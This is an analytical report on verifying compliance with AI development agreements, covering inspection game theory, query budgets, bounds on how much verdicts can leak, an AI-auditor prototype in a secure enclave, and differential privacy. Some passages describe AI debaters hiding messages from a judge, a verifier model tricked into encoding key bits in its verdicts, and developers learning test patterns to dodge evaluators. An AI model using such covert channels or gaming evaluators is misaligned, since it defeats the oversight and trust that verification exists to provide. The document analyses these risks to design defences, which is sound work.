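In the early 1960s, game theorists began to study cheats who watch the inspector. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of this work from 1961 to 1968, when it concentrated on a nuclear test ban. One of the earliest studies, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), from the research organisation RAND, considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic tremors that might be nuclear tests.

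In Dresher's game there are n periods, and the inspector has m inspections. The inspected party may violate at most once. In each period the two sides choose simultaneously, and an inspection exposes a violation only if it happens in the same period. The inspected party wins 1 if it violates and escapes, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 if it never violates. The inspector's payoffs are the reverse. Ferguson and Melolidakis point out in *On the Inspection Game* that the game assumes the inspected party knows the number of inspections and learns of each one as it happens.

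For the two developers, a period might be a week. An inspection would then be a batch of checks large enough to find any forbidden job the inspected developer had logged that week, and the query budget would limit the number of batches.

Let V(n, m) be the amount the inspected party can expect to win if both sides play as well as possible. If no inspections remain, it can cheat safely, so V(n, 0) is 1. If there are enough inspections for every period, it complies, so V(n, n) is 0. In every other case, the first period offers four possible outcomes, with these payoffs to the inspected party:

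| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | V(n − 1, m − 1) | −1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | V(n − 1, m) | +1 |

Both sides have to choose at random, because each could exploit a predictable opponent. The inspector sets the probability of inspecting, p, so that the inspected party does equally well whether it complies or violates.

With two periods and one inspection, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p. If the inspected party complies in that period, the second is worth V(1, 0) = 1 to it if the inspection has been used and V(1, 1) = 0 otherwise, for an average of p. If it violates in the first period, it wins 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, for an average of 1 − 2p. These averages are equal when p is 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the inspected party should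 violate in the first period with probability 1/3.

Longer games can be solved in the same way, working backwards from the last period. Dresher found a formula that gives the answer directly:

V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For two periods and one inspection, the formula gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, as before. The table shows the results for ten periods. The last column assumes that the cheat cannot see the inspections and that the inspector picks periods at random.

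| Inspections in ten periods | Value to a cheat that sees each inspection | Reduction from the latest inspection | Value to a cheat that sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |

Each inspection adds a little less than the one before, but the fifth still adds about 70 percent as much as the first.

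Five inspections give every period a 50 percent chance of inspection. When gain and loss are equal, that is just enough to deter a cheat that can't see the inspections. A cheat that can see them still expects to win 0.20, because it can comply until the inspector has used all five and then cheat in the time left. It wins 1 whenever the inspections run out before the last period. Against the best inspector, this happens 20 percent of the time, which is why the value of the game is also 0.20.

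The inspector can reduce this probability by saving inspections for later, but only up to a point, because saving too many would make it safe to cheat in the early periods. With one inspection and ten periods, the best plan is to use it in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/11 and in the last with probability 2/11.

### Announcing the odds

In Dresher's game the inspector wins by catching a cheat. A real inspector would usually prefer that nobody cheated, because even a detected violation means the agreement has failed to prevent one. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, allowed for this and noticed that the inspector can announce in advance how likely it is to inspect, while the inspected party can't openly threaten to cheat because it has promised to comply.

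The announcement changes the inspected party's behaviour even though the inspection probabilities stay the same. At those probabilities, complying and violating are worth the same to the inspected party, and the inspector could make complying strictly better by inspecting very slightly more often. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that the inspected party therefore complies as long as inspections remain and violates once they have run out. In the game with two periods and one inspection, this reduces the overall probability of a violation from 5/9 to 1/3. The inspected party is no better or worse off, while the inspector no longer has to deal with violations that it catches.

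The inspector has to be bound by what it announces. Otherwise, an inspector that expected compliance would be tempted to save the inspection for later, and the inspected party would realise this. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can verify. The two developers could have the automated verifier draw the random numbers, since both have examined its code.

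### More than one violation

A developer that cheated once without consequences might well do so again. Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to any number of violations, each with its own reward and a penalty proportional to that reward. The game ends when the inspector first catches a violation. Suppose each violation is worth 1 and the penalty is also 1. Over ten periods with no inspections, the inspected party can win 10. One inspection reduces this to 4.1, two reduce it to 2.1, and five reduce it to 0.33. The first few inspections are worth much more against a repeat offender, because catching it once also prevents all its later violations.

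The inspector's best strategy is the same however many violations the other side intends. This is useful because an inspector normally doesn't know when it has missed a violation. Von Stengel proves that, in a game of this type, the result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward.

Some violations benefit the violator only if completed, such as stealing enough plutonium for a bomb. Similarly, a three-week training run may be worth little if it stops after two weeks. If the violator must escape inspection in three of the ten periods to gain anything, its expected win against five inspections is only 0.03 under von Stengel's formula, compared with 0.20 for a violation that fits into one period. Three inspections are enough to reduce the expected win from the three-period violation to 0.20. A fixed inspection budget therefore deters long training runs better than short ones, and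 faster chips would weaken that deterrence by shortening the runs.

The best timing also depends on what happens after a violation is detected. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a company with 20 truckloads of toxic waste, which it can dump illegally at a rate of one a day for 20 days. Legal disposal costs half as much as the fine for dumping, and the company can carry on after paying a fine. An inspector with only one inspection should use it on the first day with a probability of one half. In von Stengel's game, which ends at the first detection, the probability of inspecting on the first day is only 1 in 21 when the penalty equals the reward. Before anyone could work out a sensible inspection schedule for an AI agreement, the parties would have to settle whether a detected violation ends the agreement.

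### When the budget runs out

In these games, nothing deters a party that knows no inspections remain. If the verifying party used its whole quarterly budget in the first month, its rival could cheat safely for the other two. The next quarter's budget would not help unless it also covered old records.

One remedy is to hide how much of the budget is left. A factory manager would almost certainly notice a team of inspectors, but an automated verifier could read records at a steady rate whether or not it had any queries left to answer. After the quarter ended, the inspected party could learn how many queries had been used and confirm that its rival had kept within the limit. Because the machine would be on the inspected party's premises, that party would also have to be unable to infer the total before then from the machine's power use or the messages leaving the building.

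Another option is to allow more inspections than the verifier expects to use. Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number, using a public randomising device. Suppose the verifier tosses a fair coin in each of the ten periods and inspects on heads, up to a maximum of eight times. It will make about five inspections on average, but has only a 2 percent chance of reaching the maximum before the last period. When gain and loss are equal, a cheat that sees every inspection can then expect to win 0.02, compared with 0.20 if there are always exactly five inspections.

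The inspected party would have to accept that the verifying party might occasionally make 60 percent more inspections than usual. It would also need a coin toss that the verifying party could not control, because a verifying party looking for secrets would use all eight inspections every time.

### Checking old records

In Dresher's game, a violation that isn't caught in the period when it happens can never be caught. With job records, it can be. If developers keep the records intact, a check in December can expose forbidden training from March, and a developer that cheats can't rely on the inspections having run out. But by December it may have been using the forbidden model for nine months.

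Avenhaus summarises "playing for time", a game he and Morton Canty used to study this problem. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. Before that, one or more interim inspections can find a violation that has already begun, but may miss it. The violator gains more the longer it goes undetected, and incurs a fixed penalty when it is detected.

With no interim inspection, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. If there is one interim inspection that never misses a violation, and the inspected party can see it happen, the inspector should hold it in the middle of the year. A violator then has six months before detection whether it starts in January or waits until July, so a penalty worth half a year's gain is enough. If the interim inspection misses a third of violations, the best date is two fifths of the way through the year,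 and the penalty has to be worth 60 percent of a year's gain.

Secrecy helps in this game too. If the inspected party can't tell whether the interim inspection has taken place, the inspector should choose a random date in roughly the first 63 percent of the year. The violator's average time to detection then falls from 50 percent of the year to 37 percent, and the necessary penalty falls with it. Avenhaus was very surprised that such a small change in what one side knows required a completely different strategy, and concluded that even an experienced analyst could hardly predict the solution of a new inspection problem from the old ones.

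Avenhaus and Krieger calculated detection times for inspections of nuclear stores and fuel plants. An authority can choose how quickly it wants to detect a violation, then work out how many inspections it needs and what miss rate it can tolerate. A few accurate inspections can detect a violation as quickly as many poor ones.

The time available to detect cheating may shrink while an agreement is in force. At the start of a pause in Gan's example, the country that is behind in AI would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the same work would take 5.7 months after two years. The leader still needs a 32 percent chance of finding out in time, so it has to monitor at roughly twice the original rate. On Gan's assumptions, the cost of monitoring exceeds what cooperation is worth to the two countries after about 19 months.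 A query budget that deterred cheating in the first year might therefore be too small in the second.

### How far to trust the numbers

Everything so far assumes the verifying party knows what its rival stands to gain and lose. Gan's payoffs depend mainly on how much a country values survival and how much it values strategic control, and he says no evidence guides either value. If the gain from cheating were twice as large as in his example, the threshold would rise from 32 to 48 percent, and the number of job-record checks would rise from 39 to 66. A developer also has reason to hide how much a secret training run would be worth to it.

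Deterrence depends on how much the inspected party has to lose. In Gan's model, a country caught cheating loses only the benefits of the agreement, because both countries go back to racing. A developer that expected the agreement to collapse soon anyway might value those benefits a tenth as much. With the same gain from cheating, its threshold would rise to 82 percent and the number of checks to 172. A party with nothing to lose will cheat unless detection is certain, so a query budget can provide evidence of its cheating but can't prevent it.

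Deterrence also requires someone willing to respond to a detected violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violation. Gan does examine this question. A country that discovers the other has secretly advanced can resume its own development, which is worth 1.0 to it, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. It therefore resumes, so its threat to do so is credible.

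Whether a country can deter cheating by threatening to join a race depends on how dangerous the race would be. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if both countries race and 20 percent if only one advances. If the chance when both race were above about 53 percent, his formula would make waiting the better choice, and a cheat could count on its rival to do nothing. The countries that most feared a race would then be the least able to deter one by threatening to join it. They would need another penalty that did not add to the danger, such as sanctions.

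The games of Dresher and von Stengel also assume that an inspection never misses a violation. Hohzaki (2011), in *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband*, notes that many researchers make this assumption and drops it. If a verifier misses one violation in three, the value of Dresher's game with ten periods and five inspections rises from 0.20 to 0.37, and bringing it back below 0.20 takes seven inspections. If the verifier misses more than half, the detection probability stays below the 50 percent threshold even with an inspection in every period, so no number of inspections will deter a single violation.

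Hohzaki also lets the smuggler decide how much to ship. When the chance of capture is the same for any amount, the smuggler does best to ship everything at once or nothing. Likewise, a cheat would have no reason to keep its violation small if the verifier were no better at recognising large violations than small ones.

### What inspections cost the inspected party

An inspection that finds nothing doesn't lower the inspected party's payoff in any of these games. In Dresher's game, a party that complies throughout gets 0 whether the inspector visits once or ten times. The limit on inspections is the number available to the inspector, and more would always be better. Some versions do penalize the inspected party for a false alarm. In Gan's model, monitoring lowers both countries' payoffs, but only by the resources it uses. He says that the harm transparency does to security lies outside his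 model.

At least one published model does include the harm from revealing secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. The openness that exposes secret arming also improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race, for instance by revealing targets. Coe and Vaynman treat inspections as free, reasoning that inspection budgets are negligible compared with the cost of arming, so the only harm from openness in their model is the advantage it gives the other side.

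In this model, an agreement works only if the inspected state is open enough that the chance of detection deters it from cheating, but closed enough that its rival would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If monitoring revealed only whether the state was arming, some imperfect level of monitoring would always work. When monitoring also reveals other secrets, the minimum needed to deter cheating may be more than the state can safely allow.

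Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Iraq believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They also point out that earlier research on how best to design verification had ignored the trade-off.

Their model treats openness as a single level and does not count inspections, questions or bits, so the two developers could not use it to calculate a budget without first estimating how much harm each answer would do. It does imply that there may be no budget both would accept. If deterring a secret training run took 228 queries and the inspected developer could safely answer only 100, they would need a verifier that revealed less with each answer, or a heavier penalty for cheating. With 100 queries, the detection probability would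 be about 64 percent, which would deter the developer only if being caught would lose it at least 57 percent as much as it hoped to gain by escaping detection.

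## How much a series of verdicts can reveal

Whether a developer can safely answer 100 queries depends on how much the answers could reveal to its rival. The parties can calculate an upper limit before the first query, because it depends only on the number of queries and the number of possible verdicts.

Suppose the verifying party may ask K queries and each verdict comes from a list of A. The first query has A possible answers, the first two together have A × A, and the whole series has A^K. The series is all that the verifying party receives, so it cannot tell apart two archives that would produce the same one. At best, it can sort the archives its rival might have into A^K groups and learn which group contains the real one. Identifying one group out of A^K takes log2(A^K) bits, so:

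leakage ≤ K × log2(A) bits

The limit holds even if the verifying party chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Those answers determine what it asks next, so there are still only A^K possible series of questions and answers.

The same reasoning limits how well a rival can guess a secret. The rival can make one best guess for each possible series of answers, so K queries with A possible answers each can multiply its chance of being right by at most A^K. For example, three yes-or-no answers can raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to at most 8 in 1,000.

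### A prototype with a signed limit

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses this limit to protect private files from an outsider's questions. Its prototype has three AI agents. One works for the verifying party and plans the questions. Another works for the inspected party and gives access to its files. The third, which Rowstron calls the auditor, is the automated verifier and sits between them. It is meant to run in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into and that can issue signed proof of which program it is running.

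Before a session, the inspected party signs a ticket stating how many questions the verifying party may ask and how many times the verifier may consult the files for each. Rowstron gives 40 and 50 as examples. The inspected party also sends a hash of every file, so the verifier will detect any later change and stop the audit. For each question, the verifier searches and reads the files, then returns one of the same four verdicts as in the two-developer case. A simple filter blocks any other reply, in case a question tricks the model into saying more.

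An answer with four possible verdicts reveals at most log2(4) = 2 bits, so forty questions can reveal at most 80 bits a session. Rowstron considers this too few to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key.

Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifying agent had to answer five broad questions about each paper, including whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. The agent broke these down into smaller questions for the verifier. Rowstron then repeated the test, giving the verifying agent the wrong paper each time.

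| | Matching paper | Mismatched paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Questions per audit | 23 to 54, average 38 | 25 to 54, average 36 |
| Audits with more than 40 questions | 7 | 6 |

Rowstron checked the unexpected answers for matching papers, and they seemed correct. The prototype also audited its own code against a draft of Rowstron's paper and correctly reported that the code at the time lacked the query budget the draft described.

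A limit of 40 questions would have cut off a third of the audits with matching papers. Allowing 54, the most that any audit used, would raise the upper bound on leakage to 108 bits.

The test provides weaker evidence about secrecy than about accuracy. The processor in Rowstron's computer had no secure enclave, so the test simulated one in software. The verifier also sent what it read to an outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the 80-bit limit does not cover what the model's provider sees. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects providers to offer models inside enclaves soon. A smaller model could already run inside an enclave, but its judgments would be worse.

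Rowstron also did not check every statement in the verdicts by hand. A coding tool with full access to the files was used as a check, and its answers differed from 11 of the 105. None of those 11 concerned whether the code matched the paper or had produced the paper's results. But the tool, like the verifying agent, ran on a Gemini model, so both may have made some of the same mistakes. The other three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete, yet 18 of their 63 answers changed when the verifying agent had the wrong paper. The code was also public, so the model may have seen some of it in training, and the code's owners had no reason to disguise it.

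### Why the verdicts come from a fixed list

An enclave keeps outsiders from reading the files, but the model inside can still repeat them in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, address this for a model that answers in ordinary sentences. They train it not to repeat sensitive material and add a monitor that rewrites any answer that seems to contain some. Their tests found negligible leakage, but their method sets no upper limit on how much could leak. If each token can carry 17 bits, a 100-token answer could carry 1,700, about 20 times as much as Rowstron's 40 verdicts. Rowstron's prototype restricts what goes into and comes out of the model and gives it no memory between uses, as Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*.

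Testing a model for leaks is a poor substitute for a fixed list. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases, at least one prompt extracted the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41 percent of those cases.

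Even honest, accurate answers can carry a hidden message if there are several acceptable ways to give them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study debates in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. A debater can slightly shift the probabilities it reports to tell the judge something unrelated to the dispute, and still win. The amount it reveals this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

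Limiting replies to four verdicts leaves much less room to leak secrets, but still some. A verifying party could ask the model to say "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" according to the next two bits of a key. If the model complied, Rowstron's filter would pass the reply, because it checks only that the word is on the list. It therefore makes sense to count two bits per query, even though an honest answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one.

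### When the limit is too high or too low

Most questions about compliance will reveal far less than the limit, because the verifying party already expects the answer. If it believes that an answer will be "yes" with probability q, the average leakage is

−q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

| Probability of "yes" | Average leakage per question | Forty independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 40 bits |
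| 90% | 0.47 bits | 18.8 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits | 0.5 bits |

Forty routine questions about whether the developer declared a job might therefore reveal about 3 bits, well below the limit of 80. But even when the average leakage is low, there can be a small chance of a large loss. Suppose a rival wants a four-digit code and asks whether it is 4217. The answer is almost certainly "no", so the average leakage is only 0.0015 bits, but a "yes" would reveal the whole code.

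*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that averages suit a channel used many times, but not attacks by an adversary who sees only a few outputs. The alternative is to measure how much the answers improve the chance of guessing the secret. One question about the code doubles that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which counts as one bit. The limit of K × log2(A) applies to this measure too.

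A limit in bits also does not measure how valuable those bits are. Someone who had learned 80 bits of a 256-bit key would still have 2^176 possibilities to try, far too many for any computer. But many systems use 128-bit keys, and a machine that tested a billion keys a second could try all the remaining possibilities for one of those in about three days. A single bit can reveal whether a rival uses a particular training technique, which could save a developer months of experiments. The parties would have to list the short, valuable secrets and restrict questions about them, because no useful budget is small enough to protect a one-bit secret.

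### How a rival could learn more

A rival that asks 20 times whether the number of chips exceeds a threshold can learn 20 bits if it uses each answer to choose the next threshold, halving the remaining range each time. If it had to submit all 20 thresholds in advance, they would divide the range into 21 parts, and the answers would reveal at most 4.4 bits. Requiring all questions in one batch would therefore protect such numbers well, but the verifying party could not follow up a suspicious answer until the next batch. The rules would also have to limit the form of the questions, since 20 questions about the number's binary digits reveal 20 bits even in a batch.

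Rowstron's limit also applies to only one session. Four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits, more than a 256-bit key contains. The verifier cannot keep a running total, because it erases its memory after each session to stop an attack from carrying over to the next. The inspected party can keep the total instead, because it signs every ticket. A budget that starts afresh each quarter suits secrets that soon go out of date, such as the release date of the next model. For a training method that stays valuable for years, the total over the life of the agreement matters. A hundred queries a quarter, each with four possible answers, could reveal up to 4,000 bits in five years.

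Outside information makes each of those bits more useful. If research papers and job advertisements had already narrowed a thousand possible training methods to eight, identifying the right one would take three yes-or-no answers instead of ten. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that share a user's personal data with other services. The system keeps a running total of what it has released, on the assumption that recipients may combine what they learn. It can guarantee that the recorded total stays within the budget, but the amount recorded for each release is an estimate of what someone could infer from it.

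The two developers would face the same difficulty if they counted each query's expected leakage against the budget instead of two bits. At 0.08 bits each, an 80-bit budget would allow about 990 routine questions. But the expected leakage depends on what the verifying party already believes, and only that party knows this. If it asked evenly balanced questions while claiming to know the answers, it could learn 990 bits.

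The time taken to answer can also leak information. In Rowstron's self-audit, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. If a rival could distinguish 16 different response times, each answer could carry four extra bits, raising the limit for 40 questions from 80 bits to 240. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which would be acceptable for a quarterly inspection.

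Refusing to answer a query can reveal as much as answering it. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes a database that holds three secret numbers and refuses to give any answer that would reveal one of them. Someone asks for their sum, learns that it is 15, and then asks for the largest. If the largest were 7, the database could answer without revealing which number it was. It has to refuse only if the largest is 5, because then all three must be 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers.

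Refusals reveal nothing about the hidden data if they depend only on the questions and the answers already given, because the person asking could have predicted them. For example, a rule could forbid any question about customers' names. If the rule instead let engineers withhold sensitive records, each refusal would point to a sensitive record.

Rowstron suggests that the inspected party could approve each question before the verifier answers it. If the inspected party checked its records before deciding, a refusal would act as a fifth verdict and raise the limit on what 40 questions can reveal to 93 bits. In Rowstron's design, the inspected party must also sign each verdict before the verifying party receives a certificate, so withholding a signature would reveal information in a similar way.

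Under a draft web standard for measuring advertising, a browser that has used up its privacy budget sends an empty encrypted report, which looks like any other, instead of a visible refusal (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Big Bird*). This works because advertisers see only totals over many people. A verifier that needs to know about one record could not use an empty report.

### What noise costs in detection

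The verifier could also protect secrets by giving some wrong answers at random. Differential privacy, the usual theory of such noise, measures the protection by the privacy loss, ε (epsilon). Changing one record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and the answer reveals very little about the record. If the verifier reverses a random quarter of its yes-or-no answers, it is three times as likely to say "yes" when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no", so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

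An evenly balanced question then reveals about 0.19 bits instead of one, but a single flag becomes weak evidence of a violation. About 75 of 300 random records from a compliant developer would receive false flags, and a forbidden run hidden in 1 percent of the records would add fewer than two more on average. The verifying party would have to judge from the total number of flags, and it would need about 82,000 answers instead of 300 for a 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. At 0.19 bits each, those answers could reveal about 15,000 bits, whereas 300 exact yes-or-no answers could reveal only 300. For a violation this rare, adding noise to separate verdicts therefore greatly increases the amount of secret information they could reveal in total.

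Getting 82,000 answers from 10,000 records would mean asking about each record several times, which would also let a rival filter out the noise. If the verifier drew new noise each time, a rival who asked the same question 11 times and took the majority answer would learn the truth about 97 percent of the time. The verifier could prevent this by always repeating its original answer. But then even asking about every record in the archive would give only about a 31 percent chance of detection.

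No cleverer kind of noise can avoid the conflict altogether. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how well anyone can tell two databases apart. In its simplest form, it requires both of these to hold:

false alarm probability + e^ε × probability of missing a violation ≥ 1

e^ε × false alarm probability + probability of missing a violation ≥ 1

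Suppose the noise must hide whether an archive complies, with ε equal to 1. A verifying party that accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm can then detect a violation at most 13.6 percent of the time. The nuclear inspectors' goal of 95 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms requires an ε of at least 2.9. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) also uses the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection, and notes that for privacy we want the adversary's errors to be high. In an inspection, the adversary is also the inspector, so high error rates let violations through.

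The conflict is milder if the noise has to hide only individual records. A violation spread over 100 records can change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to e^(100ε), so ε could in principle be as low as 0.03 per record without ruling out 95 percent detection. This requires an answer about the whole archive, which is one reason to combine many checks in one verdict.

Privacy losses accumulate as bits do, and the simplest rule is to add them, so 300 answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 30. If the parties accept a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, an older formula quoted by Kairouz and colleagues lowers the total to about 12. They also derive the lowest total that can be guaranteed. Even a loss of 12 offers little protection, because it lets the probability of a series of answers change by a factor of more than 100,000.

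Apple's early use of differential privacy had such a budget, but it reset every day, so the possible privacy loss had no limit over the life of the computer. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software that collected data on emojis, new words and searches. Each item Apple received had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total of 16 a day, or 5,840 over a year.

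Adding noise can also greatly increase the amount of data needed in ordinary statistics. *Differentially Private ANOVA Testing* (2017) describes a noisy version of a standard test for differences between the averages of several groups. In one simulation, 100 records were enough to detect a difference consistently without noise. With ε at 1 it took 5,000 to 10,000 records, and with ε at 0.01 nearly a million. A statistical agency with millions of records may have enough data for the test at ε = 0.01, but a developer with 10,000 would not. Deliberate errors also produce false alarms that somebody has to investigate.

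### What the questions reveal to the inspected party

The inspected party can also learn from the questions what its rival is looking for. A question that names one of 10,000 records can carry 13.3 bits, so 40 questions can carry up to 532 bits, more than six times the limit on the verdicts. If the verifier picks the records at random, the questions reveal nothing about the verifying party's suspicions. But if ten questions in a row concern one data centre on one weekend in March, the inspected party may conclude that the verifying party has information from an informant or a satellite.

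In Rowstron's design, the inspected party receives a full log of the verifier's questions and reasoning. It can use the log later, perhaps in court, to prove what it showed the verifier and how the verifier reached its conclusions. But the log also shows in detail what the verifier looks for. Because the inspected party sees the verdicts too, a cheating party would learn which of its attempts to hide something had worked.

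Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a similar problem in tests of AI models. In each round, an evaluator picks k tasks at random from those it knows and publishes them with the score. A developer that can't predict the tasks does best to improve its model broadly. As it sees more of them, it learns which kinds the evaluator tends to use and can concentrate on those. After t rounds, the resulting harm can reach at most a fraction

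kt / (kt + N)

of the model's upper bound, where N is the number of possible tasks. If there were 400 kinds of question and the verifying party asked 40 a quarter, the fraction would be 9 percent after one quarter, 29 percent after a year and 50 percent after two and a half years. At ten questions a quarter, it would still be only 9 percent after a year.

Truong and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that starts with 90 of 400 tasks drawn from a standard benchmark. The harm kept growing if the evaluator never changed its selection, but rose and then fell if it regularly found and filled gaps in its coverage. Asking fewer questions slowed the developer's learning but made the scores less reliable. The comparison with inspections is imperfect. A developer in their model and a cheat under inspection both benefit from learning the pattern of the tests, but the developer improves whatever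 the evaluator tests, whereas the cheat would move forbidden work to wherever the verifier doesn't look.

The verifier could hide its suspicions by mixing targeted questions with random ones, but each random question would use some of the budget. The verifier could also withhold the log and the verdicts from the inspected party until the end of the quarter, so that a cheat would have to wait months to learn whether a disguise had worked. But the inspected party could then not object to an improper question until its rival already had the answer.

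## Choosing the number of queries when each one has a price

A verifying party would like more queries than an inspected party would. They could agree on a number if they measured the benefit and harm of each query on the same scale. The calculation below tries to do this, using illustrative values rather than estimates. It does not come from the literature on verification.

Suppose catching a violation is worth V, each query has a chance q of exposing it, and each answer does harm worth c by revealing something secret. The chance that the first n queries all miss the violation is (1 − q)^n, so the parties should keep adding queries as long as

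V × q × (1 − q)^n > c

Suppose V is 100 and q is 5 percent. A query about one random job record has a 1 percent chance of exposing the hidden training run, but the verifying party might raise that to 5 percent by asking about the most suspicious jobs. The first query is then worth 5, and each later query is worth 5 percent less than the one before.

| Harm per answer (c) | Best number of queries | Detection probability | Value of detection minus total harm |
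|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 90% | 67.6 |
| 1 | 32 | 81% | 48.6 |
| 2 | 18 | 60% | 24.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 40% | 10.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 23% | 2.6 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When the harm per answer reaches 5, even the first query does as much harm as good, so the best budget is zero. Below that, small errors in the budget reduce the net value only slightly. If the harm per answer is 1, for example, any number of queries from 25 to 40 gives a net value within 1.5 of the best, so the parties could choose a round number.

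Improving the questions helps more than adding to them. If q rises from 5 to 10 percent and the harm per answer stays at 1, the best budget falls from 32 queries to 22, but the detection probability rises from 81 to 90 percent. If q falls to 2 percent, 35 queries give only a 51 percent chance of detection. At 1 percent, the figure for random job records, no query is worth the harm it does.

V also has to reflect how likely a violation is, because leakage does harm whether or not there is a violation to catch. If catching a secret training run would be worth 1,000 and there is a one-in-ten chance that one exists, V is 100. If the chance is one in fifty, V is 20, and at a harm of 1 per answer the best budget is again zero. But if the chance is low only because the rival expects queries, it is a poor reason to stop them, since a violation would then become more likely.

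Further queries about declared records are also of little use once a cheat has an easier way to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the safest route. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 60 percent chance of finding a training run in a hidden data centre. Eighteen queries about declared records already match that chance, and a nineteenth adds leakage but little protection. Baker and colleagues' rule doesn't account for the fact that the safest route may be too expensive, or that a cheat may divide its violation among several routes.

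### A minimum and a maximum

The price rule assumes that each percentage point of detection is worth the same, which is not true of deterrence, because a party that would cheat at a detection probability of 79 percent might comply at 80. Suppose preventing the violation is worth 100 and only a detection probability of at least 80 percent will prevent it. The first 31 queries are then worth nothing by themselves, and the 32nd is worth 100. Parties that decided on one query at a time would therefore ask none. The right budget is 32 queries if the harm per answer is below about 3.1, and zero if it is above.

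The parties could therefore replace the price with two limits, the lowest detection probability the verifying party will accept and the greatest leakage the inspected party will accept. The first sets a minimum number of queries. If the detection goal is D, the number must be at least

ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − q)

The limit on leakage sets the maximum number of queries. A limit of 80 bits, as in the prototype with signed tickets, allows 40 queries with four possible verdicts each, because each verdict leaks at most 2 bits.

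| Detection goal, with q at 5% | Queries needed | Possible with a maximum of 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | Yes |
| 80% | 32 | Yes |
| 90% | 45 | No |
| 95% | 59 | No |

With a detection goal of 80 percent, any budget from 32 to 40 queries satisfies both parties. With a goal of 90 percent, no budget does, because 40 queries achieve at most 87 percent.

Small technical changes can restore a usable range of query counts. Raising q from 5 to 5.6 percent would give a 90 percent detection probability with 40 queries. Alternatively, the verifier could give the same verdict for "unsure" and "error". With three possible verdicts, each answer carries at most 1.58 bits, so 80 bits would allow 50 queries, five more than the goal requires. But the verifying party would then no longer know whether the verifier had broken down or could not decide.

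### When some answers do more harm than others

The price rule can also fail if some answers are much more damaging than others. Suppose the first ten answers reveal which of a thousand training methods a developer uses, and later ones reveal only minor details. If the first ten each do harm worth 6 and the rest each do harm worth 0.5, the first query is not worth asking on its own, since it gains only 5. But 45 queries together gain 90 and do harm worth 77.5. Once the developer has lost its main secret, further queries do little harm, so the verifying party may as well ask enough of them for the total gain to exceed the total harm. If the first ten answers each do harm worth 8, the total harm from 45 queries rises to 97.5 and the best budget is zero.

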